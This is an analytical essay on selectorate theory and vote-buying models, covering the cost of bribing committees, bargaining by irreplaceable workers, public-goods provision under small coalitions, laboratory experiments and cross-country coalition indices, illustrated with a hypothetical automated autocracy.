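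Such contracts would be hard to explain to five people in secret, but later models get similar results from simpler offers. In *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal 2019), a leader approaches committee members one after another and promises to pay them when the vote takes place. Chen and Zápal call a member dispensable if the leader can still find enough votes among the rest. Such a member can only delay the decision by refusing, so a patient one accepts almost nothing. This works only if the leader's gain from the policy exceeds the combined losses of the least opposed members whose votes would be enough to pass it. Otherwise the members know that the leader would give up before buying enough votes at full price.

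If the leader instead pays at once, the first few members may be indispensable and receive full compensation for their losses. The rest are then dispensable and sell their votes for almost nothing. The leader still does better with this option, because giving up would not recover the money already spent, and the members therefore expect the leader to go through with the plan.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider members who don't know how strongly their colleagues object. The bribes are equal, offered simultaneously, and paid for a yes vote whatever the others do. Suppose each engineer's loss from the surveillance system could be anything from zero to $10 million, and only that engineer knows the amount. If the ruler bribes three engineers, each one's vote may be decisive, so a bribe certain to work has to cover the largest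 possible loss, for a total of $30 million. If the ruler bribes all five, each engineer weighs the loss by the chance that his or her own vote is decisive. A bribe of about $2.1 million each is then enough, for a total of about $10.4 million.

The savings grow quickly with the size of the group. By the same formula, a ruler who needs 4,000 out of 8,000 people could secure them by offering everyone about $45,000 each, or $357 million in total. Paying exactly 4,000 of them enough to cover any possible loss would cost $40 billion. Louis-Sidois and Musolff found that the cheapest approach is always to bribe at least about 50 percent more people than necessary, or everyone if the group isn't that large.

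They also assume that the members settle on whichever pattern of voting gives them the best chance of defeating the proposal, so the low price isn't due to a failure to coordinate. But the low price does depend on members' doubt about one another's preferences. In one of their three-person examples, everyone knows that each member would lose the same amount. One member can then accept the bribe while the other two refuse, each knowing that one more yes vote would pass the proposal. The cheapest way to be sure of passing it is to pay two members for their full loss.

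A ruler may also pay extra people to defend against a rival. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that when a rival always gets the last chance to break up the winner's coalition, a bare majority is generally not the cheapest to buy. Suppose a rival would spend up to $10 million to win over the five engineers, who now care only about money. If the ruler pays just three of them, the rival has to turn only one, so the ruler must pay each of the three $10 million. If the ruler pays all five, the rival has to turn three and can offer each no more than $3.3 million. The ruler's total bill falls from $30 million to $16.7 million.

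This reasoning explains why the ruler saved money by keeping 8,000 supporters when 4,000 were enough. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in one of the conditions under which a bare majority would be cheapest, but the ruler example doesn't depend on that condition. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the condition with an extra assumption.

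### What makes a group expensive to bribe

A secret ballot is enough to defeat Dal Bó's $5 bribe, because the ruler has to know whether each vote was pivotal. The ruler can then pay only according to the collective decision, and has to promise full compensation to three of the five engineers, a total of $30 million. The price is the same if votes are public but the ruler can offer only a flat payment for a yes vote. Louis-Sidois and Musolff get a lower price for flat payments because the members in their model are unsure of one another's preferences, whereas the engineers in Dal Bó's model all have the same known loss.

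The engineers also have to believe the promise. If exactly three voted yes, the ruler would owe each of them $10 million, so the ruler can't buy the group for $5 unless the engineers trust the ruler to pay that much. In a longer working paper with the same title, Dal Bó (2000) showed that doubts about whether the briber will pay may weaken the briber, while a reputation for great wealth can make the bribes cheaper. Even a wealthy autocrat may not be trusted, because nobody can sue an autocrat over an unpaid bribe.

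So far we have assumed that the engineers mind living under surveillance but don't mind helping to bring it about. Suppose each would also feel guilt or fear later punishment for voting yes, and would need $1 million to make up for it. An engineer bears this personal cost even if their vote doesn't decide the outcome, so the ruler has to cover it. The cheapest plan is now to pay $1 million each to four engineers, one more than the vote requires, so that no single vote is decisive. That costs $4 million, or $80 million if the personal cost is $20 million each. People who hate an outcome are therefore cheap to bribe if they feel no responsibility for it, and public votes can raise the price by making them answerable.

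The engineers can also protect themselves with a binding agreement. If anyone who votes yes must pay a large fine to those who vote no, the ruler has to cover the fine as well as the bribe, and the engineers can set the fine as high as they like. They need money of their own and someone to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó suggests that political parties enforce such agreements among legislators. Engineers under a dictatorship would have no court, though a long working relationship might partly replace one.

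The last defence is to change the voting rule so that a single refusal stops a decision. Cheap capture then fails completely. If the system needs all five engineers, every yes vote is pivotal whenever the decision passes. No engineer can take a dollar believing that the decision will pass anyway, so the ruler has to compensate all five in full, for $50 million. Louis-Sidois and Musolff reach the same conclusion for flat bribes. A ruler who needs every one of 4,000 people has to pay each enough to cover the largest possible loss. That comes to $40 billion in the running example, and the total rises in proportion to the number of people.

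A group could therefore vote to require unanimity before it votes on the ruler's proposal. Dal Bó shows that the benefit depends on who can make this change. If it needs everyone's consent, the ruler can block it by fully compensating one engineer, for $10 million. If any single engineer can insist on unanimity, the price rises to $50 million. But any one member can then also block decisions that would be good for the group. A control system that needs five separate keys to run would have the same effect and drawback.

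### Officials, technicians and committees

The selectorate model fits party officials, who are easy to replace, while the bargaining models suit people whose work produces the revenue. To apply the bargaining models, we have to count separately for each job how many people the ruler needs and how many are available. Suppose a ruler needs any 400 of 4,000 technicians and also the only person who holds the system's master key. Stole and Zwiebel extended their model to workforces with more than one group, and the Shapley value in this case gives the key holder 49.5 percent of revenue, or $990 billion, almost fifty times as much as all the technicians together. The ruler keeps the same amount as the key holder. The technicians get $5 million each, compared with $50 million each if the ruler needed no key holder.

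The bribery models apply when a group, such as a council of officers or a team of engineers who can cover for one another, decides together whether to carry out an order. They are most worrying for groups whose members dislike what the ruler plans but expect it to happen anyway. Engineers who are unwilling to take part themselves are much harder to bribe, but their refusal protects the public only if too few others are willing. If any 400 of 4,000 technicians can run a system, the ruler can ignore the 3,600 with the strongest objections.

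Bargaining and bribery models also give very different prices for the same irreplaceable people. If the ruler needs all five engineers to earn $2 trillion, fully compensating them for their losses costs $50 million in total, while the Shapley value gives them five-sixths of the revenue, or $333 billion each. In the bribery models, the ruler makes all the offers, so the engineers never receive more than it takes to overcome their objections. In the bargaining models, they can also make demands and claim part of what the ruler gains. Irreplaceable workers would do far better if they understood what their work was worth and could safely name a price.

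## What the models predict for public goods

The price of loyalty determines how much revenue goes to the coalition. Everyone else depends on public goods, and selectorate theory predicts that a ruler will stop providing most of these as the coalition shrinks.

### The most a ruler will pay

As in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a ruler who cares only about survival will provide a public good only if it costs less than it is worth to the coalition. If each of 4,000 members values a good at $10,000, the ruler will provide it only if it costs less than $40 million, however many other people would benefit.

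Suppose that the country in the running example has 80 million people, all eligible for the coalition. The public good costs $200 billion and is worth $800 billion to the population. In the single-round version of the model, provision changes with the size of the coalition as follows:

| Coalition (W) | Most the ruler will pay for the good | Does the ruler provide it? | Revenue left for the ruler |
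|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | $400 billion | Yes | $900 billion |
| 10 million | $100 billion | No | $1.68 trillion |
| 400,000 | $4 billion | No | $1.99 trillion |
| 4,000 | $40 million | No | almost $2 trillion |

The ruler drops the good as soon as the coalition falls below 20 million. Coalition members receive cash instead, but 60 million other people lose something worth $10,000 to each of them and get nothing in return. Shrinking the coalition further doesn't increase their loss, but it makes it harder to reverse. With 19 million supporters, the good would return if its cost fell by slightly more than 5 percent, while with 4,000 the cost would have to fall by a factor of 5,000.

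Governments can usually cut spending on a public good rather than abolish it. In the version of the slides that allows this, the ruler spends $10,000 on public goods for each coalition member, so the budget shrinks in proportion to the coalition, from $400 billion to $40 million.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite a historical case in the opposite direction. At the start of the 19th century, some British electoral districts had only a handful of voters, and the House of Commons spent much of its time on private bills, which members proposed for particular constituents. Reforms later created large districts, where members could no longer reward voters one by one. Bribery and private bills declined, and public policy initiated by the government replaced them.

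A small pool of eligible people can reduce provision further. If 80 million people are eligible, a challenger would still promise the $200 billion good, even if the ruler needs only 4,000 supporters and doesn't provide it. If only 8,000 are eligible, a challenger would pay at most $80 million for a public good, so nobody competing for power would offer this one. If the ruler needs 4,000 people and only 6,000 qualify, the 2002 model implies that the ruler can block any rival by keeping 2,001 of them loyal, which lowers the limit to about $20 million.

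### Goods that can survive a small coalition

Some public goods are worth far more than $10,000 to each of the ruler's 4,000 supporters. If each would give up $1 million for protection against epidemics, the ruler will spend up to $4 billion on it, and the whole population will be safer. Rich supporters may also pay more for ordinary public goods, because an extra dollar means less to them. If the value of income grows with its square root, a person with a hundred times the income will pay ten times as much for the same benefit. A coalition of such people would raise the limit from $40 million to $400 million, but the $200 billion good would still cost 500 times that.

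Outsiders benefit only if the ruler can't supply the good to the coalition alone. Clean air is hard to confine to one part of a city, but 4,000 families could live in a guarded district with its own police, hospital and water supply.

Public goods can also pay for themselves. In their 2009 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that healthy, informed and mobile citizens produce more and therefore pay more tax. The ruler compares a good's value to the coalition with its cost minus the extra tax. Suppose that schools and hospitals costing $200 billion raise annual output by $5,000 for each of 80 million people, and that half of the increase goes in tax. The ruler gets the $200 billion back and would provide them even with no supporters to please. If output rises by only $2,500 a head, the ruler is still $100 billion short, and the $40 million that the schools and hospitals are worth to the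 coalition makes almost no difference.

The numerical example in the 2009 paper has 10,000 residents and a tax rate of one half. Its equations imply that a ruler with hardly any coalition would still provide about 156 units of public goods, because that amount brings in the most revenue after costs. A ruler with 39 supporters would provide about 233, but only about 19 if machines brought in the same revenue whatever the public received. Automation could therefore reduce public goods much more by removing the need for taxpayers than by shrinking a coalition that is already small.

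AI might also make public goods cheaper. To be worthwhile for a coalition of 4,000, the $200 billion good would have to cost $40 million, or 50 cents for each of the 80 million people. Costs could conceivably fall that far for goods that consist mostly of knowledge, such as earthquake warnings or the early detection of epidemics. Such a fall is harder to imagine for flood defences or a sewage system, which need land, energy and materials even if machines do all the work. Many cheap AI services, such as tutoring and medical advice, are also easy to restrict to chosen users, so they wouldn't be public goods under the theory. A ruler who can supply them to the coalition alone has no political reason to pay for including anyone else.

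### Appeasing people or keeping them disorganised

A ruler may also provide public goods out of fear of the people outside the coalition. In the 2009 model, these people revolt if the chance of success times what they would gain is greater than what they would lose by taking part. Public goods make them more content, so they would gain less from a revolt. But some public goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and open government, also help people organise, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed.

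The danger is greatest for a ruler with a medium-sized coalition, who would normally provide enough freedom for people to organise but not enough benefits to satisfy them. In the example with 10,000 residents, this happens when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. The ruler can then prevent a revolt either by providing as much as a ruler with 662 supporters would or by cutting provision to the level that goes with 39. The results are as follows, with the amounts for 5,000 supporters and for the smallest coalitions worked out from the paper's equations:

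| Coalition, out of 10,000 people | Public goods | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 611 | The coalition's own wishes |
| 494 to 662 | 465 | The ruler appeases people |
| 39 to 494 | 233 | The ruler suppresses organisation |
| Below 39 | falls towards 156 | Mostly revenue |

Suppression shrinks the economy, but it also makes supporters cheaper to keep, because private rewards make up more of what they receive and they have more to lose if a challenger leaves them out. This advantage fades as the coalition grows, since the ruler has to pay private rewards to more people. With more than 494 supporters, appeasement is the better choice for the ruler.

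A country whose coalition shrank gradually would pass through all of these stages. The threat of protest would protect people from further cuts for a while, until the coalition fell below 494 and the ruler halved provision in a single step. A coalition of 4,000 out of 80 million is equivalent to half a person out of 10,000, far below the range in which revolt is a danger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose the numbers for illustration, so the boundaries don't apply to any real country. But the example suggests that fear of revolt protects people least when the coalition is very small.

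The choice between appeasement and suppression also depends on where the revenue comes from. Oil income and foreign aid reach a government whether or not its citizens work, so suppression sacrifices less revenue. They also make control of the state more valuable, which gives people under a small coalition more reason to revolt and the ruler more reason to keep them disorganised. In country data, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that oil and aid were associated with later losses of freedom when unrest was growing and the coalition was small, but not when it was large. Health measures were much less strongly related to oil and aid, perhaps because a clinic does little to help people organise a revolt. Income from automated industry would resemble oil income because it wouldn't depend on citizens' work.

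Rulers may respond differently to other threats. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) added coups, economic shocks and the ruler's illness to the theory, along with purges and democratisation as possible responses. Their later statistical study, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), found that leaders tend to widen the coalition when the public is the greater danger and narrow it when insiders are. The estimated risk of a revolt or coup predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolts and coups did, as we would expect if rulers act before the danger arrives.

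An automated security force would reduce the danger from crowds but not from the people who control it, so the same finding suggests a narrower coalition. If a revolt had almost no chance of success, the ruler wouldn't need to suppress a free press and might tolerate it, but would have no reason to satisfy its readers.

### What the ruler does with the surplus

The threshold applies only to public goods a ruler must provide to stay in power. A ruler with a cheap coalition can afford many others. In the single-round version, a ruler with 4,000 supporters could pay for the $200 billion good with a tenth of what is left after paying them. In the repeated-play version, loyalty costs more, and the good would take a ninth of the $1.8 trillion surplus.

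Generosity on this scale is politically safe in the basic model, as long as the ruler pays the coalition first. Spending the surplus on the public doesn't make a challenger's offer more attractive, because the challenger can already promise to spend the entire revenue. Coalition members also benefit from the public goods. Whether 80 million people have hospitals therefore depends on what the ruler wants, and two rulers with identical coalitions and budgets could treat their populations very differently.

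Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders keep part of the surplus in reserve to compensate supporters in a crisis. A cautious ruler might save a great deal for this purpose, though $1.8 trillion a year would be an extraordinary amount to set aside. Some public goods are also more dangerous to provide than others, so a ruler with any reason to fear revolt can fund hospitals more safely than newspapers.

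People who depend on a ruler's charity also can't count on it to last, because they have no means of enforcing it. In a 2023 version of *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick and colleagues found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader holds power, while private rewards make up a growing share of what the leader provides. This effect is smaller than that of coalition size. The finding concerns leaders who need support, so it doesn't show how a ruler's charity changes over time.

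The surplus may also go mostly to the workers. If the ruler needs every one of 4,000 irreplaceable workers, the ruler and each worker get $500 million in the bargaining model. The ruler then can't afford the good alone, so the public would depend on the wishes of 4,001 people instead of one. Together they could pay for it by giving $50 million each, but nobody would gain personally from contributing, since the good is worth only $10,000 to each of them.

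### Do large coalitions really require public goods?

The prediction that public goods disappear assumes that large coalitions make rulers provide them. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argued that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply this. They showed that the prediction depends on a few modelling choices that they called peculiar and that the core assumptions don't justify.

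The crucial assumption for public goods is that every supporter is pivotal. In the slides and the 2009 model, the ruler falls if a single coalition member defects, even if the coalition has millions of members. The 2002 model doesn't have that rule, but in a footnote Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues require members to "choose as if their choice matters". This assumption, common in models of voting, rules out outcomes in which everyone backs the same candidate only because no single person could change the result.

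Without this assumption, a public good is a poor way to buy support. A voter who backs the other side still gets the good if the ruler wins, so it gives them a reason to support the ruler only insofar as their vote might decide the outcome. Suppose each of 40 million voters has a one in a million chance of being decisive. If a public good is worth $10,000 to each voter, promising it gives each of them only one cent's worth of reason to vote for whoever offers it. A rival who could see how people voted could beat that offer by paying two cents per vote, or $800,000 in total, instead of spending $200 billion. Dal Bó's $5 bribe to five engineers works in the same way.

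A secret ballot prevents this, because the rival can't tell whom to pay. Voters might then choose the candidate whose policies they prefer, and public goods would again be a good way to win. But then ballot secrecy would matter as well as the number of supporters a ruler needs.

The closest thing to a reply is an earlier paper on voting by two of the theory's founders, Smith and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) argued that a vote can matter even when it has no chance of deciding the election. Suppose three villages have the same number of voters, and everyone knows which party will win. That party will build a hospital in the village that gives it the most votes. If everyone votes for it, the villages tie and each has a one in three chance of getting the hospital. If one voter stays home, that village's chance falls to zero. Voting is therefore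 worthwhile if the trouble of doing it is less than a third of what the hospital is worth to the voter.

Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita (2012), in *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game*, extended this to groups of uncertain size. When a group becomes a hundred times larger, one member's influence over the prize falls only to about a tenth of what it was. Influence over who wins falls much faster unless the election is almost perfectly balanced. They cite an estimate that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

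This explains why people in a large electorate bother to support a party, but it doesn't restore the prediction about public goods. A hospital for the most loyal village is a reward for one group, and Smith and colleagues conclude that such rewards matter more relative to policy as the electorate grows. People may even support a party whose policies they dislike. In the model, a party with millions of supporters therefore has good reason to favour loyal districts over the country as a whole.

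The objection does little to improve the outlook for people who live under a coalition of 4,000. If supporters aren't pivotal, the ruler has even less reason to win them over with public goods. But the objection does weaken the theory's explanation of why people in democracies have public goods now. They may have them partly because of secret ballots or their value as taxpayers. If so, a smaller coalition would do less harm as long as those protections survived, but automation directly threatens people's value as taxpayers.

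### Would coalition members want a larger coalition?

In selectorate theory, people outside the coalition want it larger, at least until the ruler needs about half of the selectorate, while the ruler wants it smaller. Members face a trade-off. Each new member dilutes their private rewards, but a larger coalition also forces the ruler to spend more, because members who defect have a better chance of a place in a challenger's coalition and lose less if they don't get one.

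When the coalition is small, dilution matters more. In the 2009 example, again without a threat of revolt, members are worst off when 377 of the 10,000 residents belong to the coalition. The same equations put a member's welfare at about 42 in a coalition of 10, 30 in a coalition of 39, 24.3 in a coalition of 377 and 25.2 in a democratic coalition of 5,000. Members of a medium-sized coalition could therefore gain if it either shrank or grew, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also conclude. Members of a coalition smaller than about 130 are better off than they would be in a democracy.

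This comparison assumes that members of the small coalition keep their places. People outside a coalition of 39 have a welfare of only about 15, whereas people outside the democratic coalition have almost as much as those inside it. A member of the small coalition with a one in three chance of exclusion would do about as well under democracy, so fear of a purge can make a privileged supporter favour reform.

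How strong that fear must be depends on the model. In the single-round version of the running example, a member of the coalition of 4,000 is no better off than a member of the democratic coalition. Since people outside the democratic coalition still get the public good, even a small risk of exclusion makes democracy more attractive. In the repeated-play version, a member of the small coalition gets $50 million a year, compared with about $18,200 in cash and public goods in the democracy. That member would prefer democracy only if almost certain of being excluded. The repeated-play version is more plausible about what defectors receive, so members of a coalition this small would probably oppose a larger one out of self-interest.

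Members might support a smaller coalition. In the repeated-play version, halving the coalition from 4,000 to 2,000 would double each remaining member's pay to $100 million. A member with a 50% chance of staying would get the same pay on average, and would be worse off if extra money brings diminishing returns. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith likewise expect members to oppose purges when they don't know whom the ruler will remove, and conclude that a ruler has to carry one out by surprise. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading officials to a meeting and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one at a time. Guards led them away, and the remaining officials cheered once they realised they had survived. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

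A member who is certain of staying has no such reason to oppose a purge. An engineer the ruler can't replace may be confident of staying, but an official whose work a machine could soon do can't be. The engineer would gain from a purge of officials, so the officials couldn't rely on the engineer's help to stop it.

The members and the ruler also disagree about the size of the pool. The ruler wants as many people as possible to be eligible, while the members want few because a smaller pool raises their pay. A few thousand specialists who wanted to improve their position would therefore do better to limit the training of successors than to campaign for a wider coalition.

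## Laboratory experiments on coalition size and vote buying

In a real country, it is hard to tell whether a small coalition makes a ruler stingy or a stingy ruler keeps it small. An experimenter can separate these explanations by setting the number of supporters a leader needs.

### Leaders who need one supporter or a majority

*An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014) compared democratic and autocratic groups in a game of conflict between groups. According to a grant record on Grantome, apparently for the same experiment, a democratic leader needed a majority of votes to win a bonus, while an autocratic leader needed only one other player. Democratic leaders spent more on public goods, and their citizens earned more on average. Autocratic leaders kept more of the group's wealth for themselves. The grant record describes these results as the first laboratory support for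 the theory's prediction about public goods.

*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015) then examined how leaders build a coalition over several rounds. Leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and stood for re-selection. Those who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular citizens.

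Citizens who backed a small-coalition leader also received more private goods in later rounds than citizens who hadn't, while backing a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. The small-coalition result is consistent, at least in the laboratory, with the repeated-play model's assumption that rulers keep rewarding loyal supporters.

Small-coalition leaders also took more for themselves as the rounds went on. Bausch suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. The leaders' income could also have risen because the same supporters accepted less, as *Political Life Cycles* would predict of long-serving supporters. Under either explanation, a supporter could not count on early pay continuing.

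These results are good evidence that the number of supporters a leader needs affects how the leader spends money, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of the pool of possible replacements.

The theory's predictions about war had less experimental support. In *Democracy and War Effort* (Bausch 2017), democratic leaders were more likely than autocratic ones to choose a conflict over a negotiated settlement, contrary to expectations. They also didn't mobilise more resources once a conflict began, although they put in more effort in the last round. Democratic groups punished leaders for losing more often than autocratic groups did, but winning didn't significantly help democratic leaders.

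### Buyers who pay for spare votes

The leaders in Bausch's experiment faced re-selection by their own groups. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) instead tested whether vote buyers who face a rival pay for more votes than a majority requires, as Groseclose and Snyder predicted.

In the main version, 82 students in Zurich played in pairs. One student wanted a committee of seven to approve a change, and the other wanted to stop it. Computer programs cast the seven votes, each choosing the better offer after allowing for a built-in preference against the change. The student who wanted the change made offers first, and the rival saw them before responding. The change was worth 300 points, or 6 Swiss francs, to the student who wanted it. Students earned an average of 52 francs for a session of nearly two hours.

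Four votes were enough to win. The first buyers did as follows, with all prizes and costs in points:

| Rival's prize | Voters' bias against the change | Cheapest safe coalition | Average coalition when the buyer won | Cheapest safe cost | Average total offered | Buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Slight | 7 | 5.8 | 25 | 69 | 80% |
| 12 | Strong | 4 | 5.1 | 128 | 149 | 73% |
| 60 | Slight | 7 | 6.6 | 109 | 126 | 66% |
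| 60 | Strong | 6 | 6.2 | 238 | 141 | 49% |

Successful buyers paid for more votes than they needed, as the theory predicts. But they also did this in the second case, where a bare majority would have been cheapest, so some may have acted out of caution rather than calculation. In the first case, buyers offered almost three times as much as they needed to. In the last case, about a third of buyers offered nothing, although buying a safe majority would have left them a profit of 62 points.

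The rivals should have given up whenever the first buyer could afford a safe majority. They sometimes won anyway, mostly because the first buyer had made a mistake. In 36 percent of these wins, though, the rival paid more than winning was worth. Fehrler and Schneider conclude that some people will pay simply to win. A ruler who bases payments for loyalty on what a challenger stands to gain could therefore pay too little, since someone who tries to seize a state may well care about winning for its own sake.

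Buyers also had trouble when the voters differed. A buyer has to make every member of the coalition equally expensive to win back, so that the rival has no cheap targets. When all seven voters were alike, buyers could do this by following an easy rule, paying every member the same amount, and at least 85 percent of the bribe schedules that Fehrler and Schneider examined equalised the cost. When three voters leaned towards the change and four against it, the best plan was to pay about 8 points to each friendly voter and about 40 to each of three hostile ones. Only 35 percent of the schedules matched this plan, though 70 percent came within five points of it. A ruler who has to pay both replaceable officials and irreplaceable engineers faces a much harder version of the same problem.

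Another 80 students made their offers at the same time as their rivals, as a ruler might have to do if a challenger were plotting in secret. Winning coalitions in the same four cases still averaged between 4.9 and 5.8 votes. The original model, in which the rival moves second, explained 42 percent of the variation in the number of bribes when the buyers took turns, but only 10 percent when they moved at the same time.

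Because programs cast the votes, the experiment tests only the buyers. The programs always take the better offer, whereas human voters could feel guilty, talk to one another, or doubt that the buyer will pay. Dal Bó's $5 bribe depends on how the people taking the money reason about one another, so we can't infer from this experiment whether five engineers would accept it.

### Bargaining power and equal shares

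Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) used human voters throughout in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*. They had 432 students in Valencia divide 100 points by majority vote in ten rounds, and the students earned an average of €13.13. In some groups, two parties had two members each and a third had one, and each member had one vote. Each party had a representative who negotiated for it and had to share the proceeds equally among its members.

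Any two of these parties form a majority, so the one-member party is as useful a partner as either of the others. If bargaining power decides the outcome, the one-member party should get 50 points from a deal with a larger party. If people think everyone in the winning coalition deserves an equal share, it should get 33.

Kamm and Siegenthaler estimated that when the parties had to agree on a coalition and a division of the points at the same time, about half of a party's bargaining power came from its usefulness in forming different majorities and 37 percent from its number of members. When the parties could first commit to a coalition and discuss the points afterwards, usefulness accounted for only 19 percent and the number of members for 69 percent.

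The change makes sense because a party that has already committed can't threaten to join someone else. Parties still chose to commit in a third of first-round negotiations and in all negotiations from the seventh round on. Kamm and Siegenthaler argue that they did so because committing early removes the risk of being left out.

A ruler might use the same order of events against specialists by getting them to join before anyone mentions pay. This should work best on those whose bargaining power comes from other offers. An engineer who alone can keep the system running would still have bargaining power after joining, because he or she could stop work. No party in the experiment was in that position, because the others could always form a majority without it.

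The students gave little to people whose votes they didn't need. In 73 to 91 percent of negotiations, depending on the version, the winning coalition had only as many members as it needed to win and gave outsiders nothing. In the versions without early commitment, the share of such outcomes rose with practice, from about half in the first round to about 80 percent by the last.

### Groups that elected generous leaders

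Majorities don't always behave this way. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon put 216 people, mostly students, into 24 groups of nine. In each round, every member had 100 tokens, worth 50 cents, to keep or contribute to a public good. Each token contributed paid 0.15 tokens to each of the nine members, including the contributor, so contributing benefited the group as a whole but left the contributor worse off.

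In groups left to themselves, average contributions fell from about 45 percent of members' tokens in the first round to 15 percent in the fifth and about 1 percent in the twentieth. In some groups, members could chat before each round from the sixth onwards. This raised contributions sharply at first, but they had fallen to about 13 percent by the twentieth round.

Another 16 groups elected a leader each round, who decided how much every member had to contribute. Average contributions in these groups stayed above 85 percent. The leader was free to exempt anyone, including him- or herself, and three kinds of decision were of particular interest:

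| Leader's decision | Leader gets | Other members get | Share of decisions | Leaders re-elected next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes fully | 135 tokens | 135 each | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| Only the leader is exempt | 220 tokens | 120 each | 6.9% | 30% |
| The leader and four others are exempt | 160 tokens | Four get 160, four get 60 | 3.4% | 60% |

Five members could have exempted themselves at the expense of the other four and kept the same leader in office indefinitely. Each of the five would have earned 25 tokens more per round than under full contribution. Only two groups did this. If leaders and supporters cared only about their own pay, we would expect far more exploitation.

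One reason may be that exploitation reduced the group's total earnings, from 1,215 tokens per round when everyone contributed to 1,040 when five members were exempt. In Kamm and Siegenthaler's experiment, excluding people did not reduce the total, which was fixed at 100 points.

The choice of leader also mattered. Voters knew how much each member had given in the first five rounds, and ten of the 16 groups began by electing their most generous member. When the least generous members held office, they required full contributions in only 16.7 percent of their decisions, compared with about 80 percent for other leaders. Hamman and colleagues attribute the high provision mainly to groups picking generous leaders and removing selfish ones. In other studies, part of the apparent effect of large coalitions may likewise come from letting the public choose the leader, which people outside a coalition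 of 4,000 could not do.

The game also protects outsiders in a way that a real dictatorship would not. A leader could excuse favoured members from contributing but couldn't keep what the others contributed, and everyone received the public good. By Hamman and colleagues' payoff formula, if a leader exempted only one supporter, the other seven members would get 105 tokens each, compared with the 60 that outsiders get when five members are exempt. Outsiders in this game therefore do better as the exploiting coalition shrinks, the reverse of what selectorate theory predicts.

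In a second experiment, with 12 more groups, members could decide each round whether to submit to an elected leader or keep control of their own tokens. Those who couldn't talk beforehand contributed 11.4 percent of their tokens. Those who could chat before each round contributed 60 percent on average, and three of their six groups sustained full contributions most of the time. People apparently need to talk before they can create an institution that restrains selfishness, and a ruler who keeps the public disorganised would make such talk difficult.

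One group that did exploit its minority had first contributed fully, or almost fully, for several rounds. Its leader then proposed over the chat that five members give nothing and four give everything, adding, "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4". Four others agreed. Each of them gained about 12 cents a round, and each person they exploited lost about 38 cents. The victims were anonymous and could retaliate only by voting for someone else. Accepting 12 cents at a stranger's expense is weak evidence of what a technician would do if ordered to fire on a crowd, when refusing could mean prison. It is also weak evidence that thousands of technicians would stay united, since this deal needed only five people in one chat to agree.

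Even so, the coalition of five fell apart for a while after one member failed to vote for the leader, who took offence and tried to make that person contribute as punishment.

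## Country statistics: coalition size, spending and oil wealth

Nobody keeps a list of the people a president or dictator depends on, so researchers estimate the size of the coalition from the rules by which leaders gain and keep office. Countries with larger estimated coalitions have healthier and freer populations, as selectorate theory predicts. These countries are also mostly rich democracies, so political scientists disagree about how much of the difference comes from coalition size.

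### Measuring a coalition nobody has counted

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave a country one point for each of four features:

- The government is not a military regime.
- The ruler did not inherit the position.
- The ruler did not take office in an unopposed election.
- Stable political groups compete for influence.

They then divided the total by four, so their index of W has only five possible values, from 0 to 1. Their index of S has three values, for countries with no legislature, an appointed one or an elected one. As Clarke and Stone pointed out, any democracy should score 1 on both.

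Neither index measures how many people are in the coalition, so a king who needs fifty relatives and a king who needs half a million landowners could get the same score. The indices also fail to separate the coalition from the pool it comes from. W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, which makes them the same variable for statistical purposes. The original data therefore can't test the claim that a large pool of substitutes makes loyalty cheap.

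Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, proposed a replacement based on V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on the politics of almost every country since 1789. The new indicator combines four ratings, which cover the independence of the body that oversees elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers that parties face, and whether succession is closed, meaning that a family, the military or a single party picks the ruler. It puts the ratings on a common scale, averages them and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

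The new index takes thousands of values instead of five, but it still doesn't count the people in a ruler's coalition. The rating for closed succession uses whichever of the three routes is most pronounced, so a ruler picked by a party with millions of members can score as low on that rating as one picked by a royal family.

In tests on 30 policy outcomes, the new index generally fitted the data better than eight standard measures of regime type, both across all countries and within autocracies and democracies separately. This is encouraging for the theory, because an index that only separated democracies from autocracies could not explain differences within either group. But party freedom and independent elections may affect policy for reasons unrelated to the number of supporters a ruler needs.

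### Did coalition size matter once democracy was accounted for?

The 2003 book reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived about 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. At the growth rates it reported, a large-coalition country starting with $2,000 per person would have $23,627 after a century, while an otherwise similar small-coalition country would still have $2,000.

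Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wanted to show that these were not simply effects of democracy, so they controlled for it. They predicted each country's democracy score from its coalition and selectorate, and used the part of the score that the prediction missed as the control variable. Clarke and Stone objected that this leftover part is, by construction, unrelated to coalition size. Everything that large coalitions and democracy have in common therefore counts as an effect of the coalition, as if the regression had left democracy out. In a simple regression on government spending, Clarke and Stone got the same estimate for coalition size, 7.76 percentage points of GDP, with this control and with no control at all.

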